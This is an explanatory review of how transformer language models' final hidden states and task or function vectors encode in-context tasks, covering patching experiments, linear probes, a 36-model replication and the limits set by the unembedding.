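# The final hidden state of transformer decoders: does it cluster by task, and what does it encode?

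## What are a final hidden state and a task vector?

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are decoder transformers, neural networks that take a piece of text and assign a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. The network represents each word-piece as a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and every layer revises it. The vector for one word-piece after a given layer is called a hidden state. The final hidden state is the vector that the last layer produces for the last word-piece of the prompt, and it is the only one the network uses directly to predict the next word-piece.

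Researchers compare final hidden states across many prompts to learn what a model represents when given a task. For example, prompts that ask for capital cities might produce one cluster of vectors, and prompts that ask for French translations another. Related work takes vectors from the middle of the network and inserts them into the model while it processes other prompts, which can make it carry out a task that those prompts never mention. These are called task vectors, although the term has other meanings too.

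### One prompt, from text to prediction

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →", a competent model continues with "Rome", although the prompt contains only two examples and no instruction about capitals. This is in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) selected queries that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered correctly after ten examples. Given the same queries with no examples, GPT-J was right 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Information from the examples must therefore reach the place where the model makes its prediction.

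A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols such as the arrow). The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. All the vectors have the same length, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

The vectors then pass through the layers (28 in GPT-J and 80 in the largest Llama 2). Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and projects the result back to full length. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, 2025) write the averaging step as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors that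 the head computes from the hidden states, and d_k is the length of a key vector. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

Attention heads never use information from later positions, so the vector at "Japan" contains nothing about Italy. Only the vector at the last arrow, the final token of the prompt, can contain information from the whole prompt. We call this token's position the final position, at any layer.

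Todd and colleagues describe what happens there as a running sum:

h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + a_l1 + … + a_lJ

The hidden state after layer l is the hidden state after the layer below, plus the output m_l of the MLP, plus the outputs of the layer's J attention heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so its final hidden state at an arrow is the arrow token's starting vector plus 476 additions (28 layers of 17 components). Many papers call this running sum the residual stream. Textbooks describe attention as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. This is equivalent to cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the results, so researchers can isolate the contribution of a single head.

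After the last layer, L, two operations remain. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives them in one line:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

LN is the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain learned in training. W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row and the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities, and "Rome" should get the highest one.

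Vision-language models use a transformer decoder to process images as well as text. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) studies three such models. One, LLaVA-v1.5, converts visual features into vectors like those its language model uses for tokens, while another, Mantis-Fuyu, applies a linear projection to patches of the raw image. The image then occupies a series of positions in the sequence, and the final position can draw information from them as it does from text.

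### Two vectors at the last arrow

Most of the research has studied two points on this path. One is the final hidden state, which is h_28 in GPT-J. The other is a hidden state at the same arrow but halfway up or lower, such as h_12. Both have the same number of dimensions, and h_28 is h_12 plus what the next sixteen layers add.

After layer 12, sixteen more layers of attention heads and MLPs can draw on "Italy" again and produce something that favours "Rome", whereas after layer 28 only the normalisation and the unembedding remain. A finding about h_12 may therefore not hold for h_28, and a vector that is useful in the middle of the network may not persist to the final layer.

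*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) found that the final layer tended to move the hidden state further than the middle layers did in every architecture examined. It measured this on 100 samples from LAMBADA, a test of next-word prediction. Even the state one layer below the top may therefore be a poor substitute for the final one.

Two researchers can take the "last-layer hidden state" from the same model and prompt and get different vectors, depending on whether their software has already normalised it. According to *Model outputs*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used library, the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the vector returned as the "last hidden state", because some models normalise that vector before returning it. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*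 (2026) reports that entry 12 in the library's list is already normalised, so it is not the raw output of layer 12 that its number suggests. TransformerLens, another common toolkit, exposes each layer's output separately from the final normalisation, as documented in *TransformerBridge Model Structure*.

The difference matters for any study of grouping because rescaling a whole vector changes its distances to other vectors but not its angles to them. The learned gains stretch some coordinates more than others, which can change both. In an experiment on T5, an older model with a separate encoder and decoder, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* found that applying the final normalisation raised the recovery rate of a simple readout by 38 percentage points. Normalisation adds no information to a vector, so the improvement came from scale and calibration.

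Angles between raw vectors can also be sensitive to the choice of prompts. Tsatsos compared a direction in one model with its counterpart in a successor, and the raw cosine between them ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different sets of prompts. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the cosine.

A study should therefore report the layer, the position and whether the vector comes from before or after the final normalisation. Luo and colleagues, for instance, specify the raw output of a layer at a particular delimiter token. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, which is reasonable for the purpose but gives a different vector from the state at the final position.

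### The meanings of "task vector"

The term "task vector" originally referred to weights, not prompts. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning (further training) on a task: τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. The vector has one entry for each weight in the model. Adding it to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, while subtracting it moves them in the opposite direction. For GPT-2 Large, subtracting a task vector obtained by fine-tuning on toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

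*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) still uses the term in this sense, which can mislead readers looking for evidence about hidden states. For example, *MMIU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about several images, fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52 tasks, compared the weight differences, and found that similar tasks cluster together. This result describes how training changes weights. It does not show whether the vectors that one fixed vision-language model computes from different prompts cluster by task.

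In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used the name for activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, instead of weights, and noted in a footnote that this overloads the term. Their task vector is a hidden state taken from an intermediate layer at the final arrow. Inserting it into a prompt that has no examples makes the model perform the task. Todd and colleagues built a related vector, the function vector, by adding up the average outputs of a few attention heads. Saglam and colleagues use a weighted sum of heads, which they also call a task vector, and note that the field has no consensus on how to compute one. All of these researchers judge a vector by the same standard, that inserting it in the right place should make the model perform the task.

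"Task vector" is also used more loosely to mean whatever vector sits at the end of a prompt. Luo and colleagues come close to this usage when they describe the representation at a final token position as the task vector, although they took their vectors from intermediate layers and tested them by insertion. Readers who think the term refers only to a token position may apply it to any last-token embedding from any layer, including the final hidden state. Experiments are needed to determine whether the final hidden state can induce a task.

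### What counts as a task

Todd and colleagues treat a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as country to capital, word to antonym, or present tense to past, which a prompt demonstrates with example pairs. Ilharco and colleagues needed something they could train on, so they define a task as a dataset and a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The mapping is more useful for prompts because it doesn't depend on how the task is expressed. Luo and colleagues express each task in three ways. For example, a prompt can specify the same country-to-capital task with the instruction "The capital city of the country:", with text pairs such as Greece and Athens, or with pictures that each have the right city beside them. With images, a task is often a type of question, such as what colour or flavour the food in the picture has.

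A task is different from a topic. Todd and colleagues have one dataset that pairs countries with capitals and another that pairs countries with currencies. Both are about countries, but the right answer to "Italy" is different in each. In their news task, the model must label a story as business, sport, world news or science and technology, so the topic changes from prompt to prompt while the task stays the same.

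A task is also narrower than a category of tasks. Hendel and colleagues sort their tasks into algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual-knowledge categories, and "France → Paris" shares a category with "Macron → French". Hidden states that separated only the four categories would not distinguish the individual tasks. The clearest contrast in their set is between returning the first item of a list and returning the last, because the input lists and possible answers are the same and only the rule differs.

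The boundaries between other tasks are less clear. Todd and colleagues treat naming the country of a landmark and naming the country of a national park as two tasks, but both could reasonably be called "say where this is". Any measure of how well hidden states group by task depends on such decisions. Most tasks in this literature are also very small, with answers of a single word or token. A request to summarise a contract politely in French is harder to reduce to one mapping.

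### Grouping, decoding and use

When researchers write that a hidden state "represents the task", they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that hidden states cluster by task implies the least about how the model works. It means that vectors from prompts with the same task lie closer together than vectors from prompts with different tasks. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) makes this claim about hidden states at the last token, and finds that the clustering tends to improve in higher layers.

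A separate claim is that the task can be decoded from the hidden state, usually with a linear probe. A researcher records the hidden states at one layer, labels each with its task, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. In the simplest case, with two classes, the probe computes a score w · x + b from the hidden state x, where w and b are learned in training. Only the part of x that lies along w affects the score. One direction among 4,096 may therefore be enough to tell two tasks apart, even if differences in wording and answer scatter the prompts so widely in the other directions that no groups appear. Compact, well-separated groups usually make decoding easy, but a probe can also succeed without them.

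A good score also doesn't show what the probe has detected. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, and on a new set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. A probe for tasks could likewise respond to something correlated with the task rather than to the task itself.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing the information changes what the model does. Establishing this requires an intervention such as patching, which overwrites an activation in one run of the model with an activation saved from another run. Distances and probes cannot establish it because they only measure a finished computation.

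Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether the task could be decoded from hidden states in Google's Gemma V3 models and whether patching those states into another prompt made the model perform it. Linear decoders could identify the task, out of fourteen, from tokens throughout the context. Patching in hidden states from the colon just before an answer often made the model perform the task on a prompt without examples. States from most of the other formatting tokens did not do so reliably, even though the task could be decoded from them. A failed patch at one token is only weak evidence that the model ignores the task information there, because Li and colleagues also found that models rely on more distributed representations for more complicated tasks.

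## How are task vectors extracted, and which layers do they come from?

The idea that a model compresses the examples in a prompt into one vector dates to 2023, when Hendel and colleagues described task vectors and Todd and colleagues independently described function vectors. Both groups found the strongest effects in the middle layers or somewhat earlier.

### Separating the examples from the query

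In-context learning might not involve a task vector at all. A model could compare the new query with each example in turn and adapt whichever fits best, in which case no single vector would ever stand for the task. Hendel and colleagues tested a simpler possibility, which they write as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the transformer, S is the set of examples and x is the query. The learning part, A, computes a vector θ from the examples alone. The rule-applying part, f, produces the answer from θ and the query, without using the examples again. Hendel and colleagues put the boundary between A and f at some layer L, so the first L layers compute θ at the final arrow and the remaining layers apply it.

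In an ordinary run of the model, attention heads at the arrow can attend to the query below layer L, so the arrow's hidden state at layer L may already contain part of the answer. Above layer L, they can still attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs. In the first, the examples come before a dummy query such as "Plum", and the researchers save the arrow's hidden state after layer L. In the second, the prompt contains only the real query and an arrow, and they replace the arrow's hidden state at layer L with the saved one. This way, the saved vector contains nothing about the real query, and the second run has no examples to attend to. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but accuracy was poor.

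The blog post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* demonstrates the procedure on Llama 2. The model continued the prompt "France ->" with "Italy". The blogger then ran the prompt "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", saved the last token's hidden state at layer 14, and patched it into the "France ->" prompt at the same layer. The output changed to "Paris". The source prompt's own answer was "Tallinn", so the patch carried over the relation between countries and capitals rather than the answer itself.

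### The peak in the middle layers

Hendel and colleagues ran the experiment on 18 tasks, all with single-token answers, and on seven models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For each model, they tried different values of L on a development set and kept the best. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, which was similar across the three LLaMA models even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

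With the best layer L, patching kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither examples nor a patch, the same models reached only 10–20%. When asked for a country's capital, LLaMA 13B was 17% accurate with the query alone, 84% with the patch and 86% with the examples in the prompt.

On some tasks, patching in the vector worked much less well than the averages suggest. Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples but only 26% from a patched vector. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case perfectly from examples but only 46% of the time from the vector. On other tasks, the vector could add little because the model already did well without examples. LLaMA 30B, for instance, returned the first item of a list 96% of the time with no examples. The vector also did better than the examples on some tasks, such as naming the next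 letter of the alphabet, where GPT-J scored 100% with the vector and 86% with examples.

These results show that a model can work from the vector alone, but in normal use the examples are still in the prompt, and the layers above L might rely on them instead. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task and patched in a vector from another task that takes the same inputs. For instance, they gave it examples of present to past tense ("go" to "went") and inserted the vector for present to gerund ("go" to "going").

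| Examples in the prompt | Vector patched in | Accuracy on the examples' task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of list | First item of list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model's answers mostly fitted the vector's task, even though the attention heads above the patch could still attend to examples of the other task. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures alone that the model uses the vector. However, it comes from only three pairs of tasks, and in two of them about a fifth of the answers no longer fitted the vector's task.

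### What the vectors look like

For LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors for each task, varying both the examples and the dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same category, such as the translation tasks, tended to lie near one another. Histograms of the distances between vectors also showed that vectors of the same task were closer to each other than to vectors of other tasks.

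This is probably the best-known plot of hidden states grouping by task, and its vectors come from the intermediate layer that worked best for patching. Most of the tasks also differ in their input and answer words, so the plot alone can't show that the vectors group by rule rather than by vocabulary.

Hendel and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors with the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For LLaMA 13B, the lists sometimes included words describing the task. The top 20 tokens included "English" and "translate" for the French-to-English vector, and "alphabet" and "preceding" for the previous-letter vector, although none of these words had appeared in the prompts.

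Other models gave different lists. GPT-J's capital vector decoded to "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and other cities, and its gerund vector to "getting", "storing" and "working", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. A vector can set a task without decoding to anything readable. Pythia 12B's vectors mostly decoded to single letters and common words like "the" and "in", but with them patched in, the model converted letters to lower case every time and named capitals 58% of the time, up from 19%.

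Readable tokens may also have no role in the computation. *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* describes an informal test in which Llama 2 was given sequences of numbers to reverse. Applying the logit lens to the attention output of a middle layer produced the token "reverse", but subtracting that token's embedding did not change the model's answer. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a decoded word as the instruction the model follows.

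### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged GPT-J's hidden states at the final position over many prompts with antonym examples, then added the average to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples. At layer 12, this made the model give the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They suspected that the hidden state contained much that was unrelated to the task, so they looked for the components that carried the task information.

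They considered only attention heads, since heads are what moves information from the examples to the final position. For each task t and each head j in layer l, they first computed the head's mean output over the set P_t of prompts with correct examples:

ā_lj = (1/|P_t|) · Σ a_lj(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

They then took prompts in which the answers were shuffled among the examples, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Oslo, Italy →". Such a prompt no longer demonstrates the rule, so the model is less likely to say "Rome". While the model processed the shuffled prompt p̃, they replaced the output of a single head with its mean from the correct prompts. The causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer y:

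CIE(a_lj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives y after the shuffled prompt, and := marks the replacement. A head scores highly if restoring its output alone recovers some of the lost accuracy. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. Even the most influential head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points.

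The function vector for a task is the sum of the mean outputs of the highest-scoring heads, the set A:

v_t = Σ ā_lj, summed over the heads in A

The method uses 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The heads are the same for every task, but their mean outputs differ by task. Most of the selected heads in GPT-J are in the early-middle layers, but one is in layer 24 of 28. At the final position, the selected heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

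Hendel and colleagues overwrote the hidden state, whereas Todd and colleagues added a vector v_t to it at the final position, so that h_l became h_l + v_t. Todd and colleagues usually added it about a third of the way through the layers, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B. The results below are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

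| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Prompts with shuffled examples are an easier test than prompts without examples because they still show the layout and the kind of answer required. On prompts without examples, the function vector did far better than the average hidden state, which raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5% when added in the same way. Hendel and colleagues replaced the existing state instead of adding to it, so their results don't conflict with this low figure.

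On 34 tasks beyond the six main ones, adding task vectors to prompts without examples gave an average accuracy of 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B, although it helped GPT-J little on a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, though less consistently across prompt formats. After the prompt 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of GPT-J's continuations that contained the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

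Later work has chosen the heads in other ways. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects them by how far their outputs on a task deviate from their average, which avoids a separate patching search. When the prompts changed, seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same.

### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector might simply raise the scores of all words of a certain kind, such as capital cities, with the query determining which one is chosen. Decoding the vectors gives some support for this. The capital vector in GPT-J decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector decodes to past-tense verbs. However, the English-to-French vector decodes to nonsense.

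Todd and colleagues tested whether the tokens a vector decodes to account for its effect. For each vector, they searched for a new one that gave almost the same probabilities to the original's top 100 tokens, then used it in place of the original. The new vector failed on most tasks, with accuracy falling from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 70.5% to 5.7% on capitalising words. Accuracy held up best on naming a country's capital, where it fell from 83.2% to 58.1%. Matching the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, improved accuracy on most tasks but lowered it to 29.0% on naming capitals. Two vectors can therefore decode to nearly the same tokens and still have very different effects when inserted in the middle of the network.

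Antonyms also give an argument against treating the function vector as a constant offset between word vectors. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding v again should give the vector for "big" again, since "big" is the antonym of "small". Then 2v = 0, so v is zero and the two words have the same vector. A constant offset therefore cannot produce both answers, yet one function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms in general. The layers above the insertion must be combining it with the query.

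The changes in the output fit this account. With the query "South Africa", adding the capital vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised the log-probability of "London" by only 1.3, even though "London" is one of the words the vector itself decodes to.

Todd and colleagues also tested inserting the vector at higher layers. On most tasks, its effect fell sharply about two-thirds of the way up and was near zero in the late layers, where little computation remains to combine it with the query. The drop was steepest in the largest models, and in Llama 2 70B it came after layer 48 of 80. In GPT-J, the effect varied less from layer to layer on tasks that only select an item from the prompt. The drop on most tasks suggests that the vector does not act by directly raising the scores of certain words, because it should then have worked at least as well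 in the late layers.

### Adding function vectors together

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors sometimes combine by addition. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and the task of naming the capital of the last country. They built a vector for this from three others:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". In GPT-J, the combined vector was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted for the task itself and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But in Llama 2 13B, the combined vector reached only 37%, against 73% for the extracted vector and 86% for the examples. Combining "last" with English-to-French translation was right only 6% of the time in GPT-J. Adding vectors works for some tasks and models, with no clear rule for which.

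In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how several examples combine into one function vector, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They computed a vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. They then let the final position attend to just one example and the query, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and kept most of the full vector's effect on prompts without examples.

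The weights depend on the other examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fitted several rules with examples that fitted only one. The heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples, and this preference grew when the examples could exchange information through attention in earlier layers. Two prompts for the same task can therefore have somewhat different function vectors, and averaging over prompts hides the difference.

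### A replication on 36 models

The two original papers covered a handful of models, nearly all from the GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Llama families. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the experiments on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 of the simple tasks from the original papers: antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages.

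For each model and task, they tried both methods at every layer. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads used to build the vector from 2 to 1,024, and the factor that multiplies it from 0.5 to 64. They then compared each method's best result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached each fraction of that accuracy.

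| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the model's ordinary accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. Several model families showed no improvement or got worse across these two methods and a third that contrasts the predictions of different layers. Some models did not respond at any layer. Where the vectors worked, the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so the agreement Hendel and colleagues saw among three LLaMA models does not hold for models in general.

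The number of heads needed varied just as much. In GPT-J, two heads (0.4% of the total) were nearly enough for the country-to-capital task, much as Todd and colleagues would expect. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation out of English generally needed more heads than translation into it, and worked poorly in many models. The weak English-to-Spanish results for Pythia in the original paper look like an early sign of this.

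Instruction tuning tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues ran task vectors on seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, and all seven responded reasonably well. They did not run task vectors on the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families because of changes in the software. The function vector for Gemma 2 27B performed especially poorly. They compared the models' architectures and found no feature that accounted for the differences.

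Other researchers have had similar trouble with methods that change a model's behaviour by adding vectors in general. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists both 2023 papers among demonstrations in constrained settings. It notes that under more thorough evaluation, such vectors often have inconsistent effects on individual inputs, or even the opposite of the intended effect.

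The original experimental results still hold after the replication. GPT-J and the Llama models respond to these vectors, and in the conflicting-task test LLaMA still follows an inserted vector over the examples in its prompt. But the replication undermines the broader claim that language models in general compress a task into one vector that a fixed recipe can extract. Da Silva and colleagues go further and call the assumptions behind the methods flawed, but an insertion could fail either because the model has no compact representation of the task or because the recipe misses it. The Mistral result suggests the second explanation, since a vector eventually worked there, though only when it included far more than a handful of heads. Tasks more complex than these one-word mappings raise further doubts.

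### The final layer

Neither of the 2023 papers was about the final hidden state. The t-SNE clusters of Hendel and colleagues come from an intermediate layer, so they are not evidence that final hidden states cluster by task. Todd and colleagues built function vectors mostly from attention heads in lower layers and found that inserting them into late layers had almost no effect. This shows that late layers cannot use such vectors, but not whether the final hidden state of an ordinary prompt still identifies the task.

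*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the way transformers encode the task changes between the middle and late layers. In the middle layers of the transformers it examined, hidden states lay close to a small subspace that encoded the task. The late layers still contained information about the task, but a linear projection could no longer recover it as a separate direction. The paper leaves open how the late layers encode this information.

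Adding a vector to the final hidden state can also improve a model's answers, provided that the vector changes with the query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran queries through a model twice, with and without examples in the prompt, and recorded the final hidden state each time. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without examples. For a new query with final hidden state h, they add Wh to h before the unembedding. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier kinds of task vector.

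Kwon and colleagues also call Wh a task vector, but it differs in kind from the 2023 task vectors. A 2023 vector taken from "Plum →" can be inserted unchanged after "Italy" or "Japan", and the layers above compute the answer. No such layers remain above the final hidden state, so Wh has to contain the correction for the particular query. The matrix W, which Kwon and colleagues fit outside the model, stays the same across queries.

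## What must the final hidden state encode to predict the next token?

Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come between the final hidden state and the prediction, so we can work out much of what the state can contain before plotting any clusters. If two prompts produce the same next-token probabilities, their normalised final states are usually identical, even if the prompts set different tasks. The normalised state can therefore contain information about the task only to the extent that the task affects these probabilities.

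### From the probabilities back to the state

Let z be the final hidden state after normalisation and w_i the row of the unembedding for token i, so that the token's logit is w_i · z. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum over the vocabulary. That sum cancels in a comparison of two tokens:

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · z

Every pair of tokens gives one linear equation for z. In Llama-3.1-8B, z has 4,096 coordinates, so 4,096 independent equations determine it, and the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens provides more than enough. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson et al., 2025) proves a version of this result for someone who sees only a model's probabilities. From the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of coordinates in z, they can compute z multiplied by an unknown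 but fixed matrix.

The argument requires the unembedding to have full column rank, so that any change to z changes at least one logit. It also requires that no change to z shifts all the logits equally, because such a shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Since there are far more tokens than dimensions, either condition would fail exactly only by coincidence.

The equation involves the whole distribution, not just the top answer. Two prompts that both make "Rome" 90% likely can have different final states if they divide the remaining 10% differently. Late layers seem to settle the order of these less likely tokens. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to every layer of GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. Where the top prediction stopped changing well before the last layer, the later layers tended to settle the second-ranked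 token next, then the third, and so on. An untrained copy of the model with random weights showed the same order up to the fourth token, so the order may come from the architecture rather than from training. A classifier was 91.4% accurate at identifying, from a hidden state, which rank the model was settling. The paper calls each rank a "task", but in a different sense of the word, so this result is not evidence that hidden states identify the task a prompt sets.

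### A vocabulary of four words

A model with two dimensions and four tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of its unembedding be (2, 0) for "cold", (−2, 0) for "hot", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (0, −2) for "Tokyo". Suppose four prompts lead to these states:

| Prompt | Task | State z | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of "hot" | Antonyms | (1.5, 0) | cold |
| English for "froid" | Translation | (1.5, 0) | cold |
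| Antonym of "cold" | Antonyms | (−1.5, 0) | hot |
| Capital of France | Capitals | (0, 1.5) | Paris |

For the state (1.5, 0), the logits of the four tokens are 3, −3, 0 and 0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 90.7%, 0.2%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The top answer for each of the other states also has a probability of 90.7%.

The states for the two antonym prompts are 3 apart, the largest distance in the table. The states for the antonym of "hot" and the translation of "froid" are 0 apart, even though the tasks differ. The state for the capital prompt is 2.12 from each of the others. The states are grouped by answer, and nothing in them distinguishes the antonym task from the translation task.

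In a real model, the two prompts with the answer "cold" would probably have slightly different distributions. "Chilly" might be a plausible second choice for the translation but a poor one for the antonym. We can represent this by giving every vector a third coordinate, which is 0 for the four original tokens, and adding "chilly" with the row (0, 0, 2). The translation prompt now ends at (1.5, 0, 0.5) and the two antonym prompts at (1.5, 0, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0, −0.5). "Cold" is still the top answer for both the translation and the antonym of "hot", but "chilly" has a probability of 10.9% for the translation and 1.6% for the antonym.

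A linear probe on the third coordinate separates these two tasks perfectly. The states still don't cluster by task, because the two prompts with the answer "cold" are 1 apart and the two antonym prompts are 3 apart. Information in the tail of the distribution can therefore make a task easy to decode without making its states cluster.

### Weak directions and discarded length

Now suppose the row for "chilly" is (0, 0, 0.02) instead. The states, the distances between them and the accuracy of the probe don't change. But "chilly" now has a probability of 4.36% after the translation prompt and 4.28% after the antonym prompt, so the third coordinate hardly affects the prediction.

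The third coordinate has become a weak direction of the unembedding. In general, a step of length δ along a direction with singular value σ moves the logit vector a distance of σδ, and σ can be very small. A real final state could hold task information in such weak directions. A probe would find that information, although it would have almost no effect on the next token.

Weak directions also make it harder to compute the state from the probabilities. Nazir and colleagues got worse results from the first d tokens of the vocabulary than from a random set of d + 100. They suspect that some of the first tokens have almost linearly dependent rows, so that several equations are nearly redundant.

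The normalisation also discards some information. It rescales the raw state h, so h and 2h give practically the same z and the same prediction. (A small constant in the formula makes the results differ slightly.) Some models also subtract the mean of the coordinates. The raw state can therefore contain one or two numbers, its length and in those models its mean, that have practically no effect on the prediction. This is little information, but it can greatly change the distance between raw states. Two raw states that point in the same direction, with lengths 50 and 100, are 50 apart but predict the same token with practically the same confidence.

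### Fewer dimensions than tokens

The four-word model cannot produce every distribution over its four words. The logits of "cold" and "hot" always add to zero, and so do those of "Paris" and "Tokyo", so p(cold) · p(hot) = p(Paris) · p(Tokyo) for every state. After "The tap water can be", a good model would give "cold" and "hot" nearly 50% each, but this one can never give both more than 25%.

Large models have the same kind of limit, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described for earlier neural networks. A table of logits with one row for each of n prompts and one column per token has rank at most d, because each row is W_U z for some z, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains. The corresponding table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. If the table of log-probabilities for the true distributions of natural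 language has a higher rank, the model must get some of those distributions wrong.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on the size of the model. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) trained output layers of restricted rank on top of frozen language models. Performance began to drop when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has about four times that many dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that the limit does not, in theory, restrict which token the model can rank as most likely.

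The same 4,096 numbers must produce the right answer and determine the probabilities of some 128,000 tokens, so none are reserved for how the task affects unlikely tokens. A task cannot change the probability of one unlikely token without also affecting others with similar rows in the unembedding matrix.

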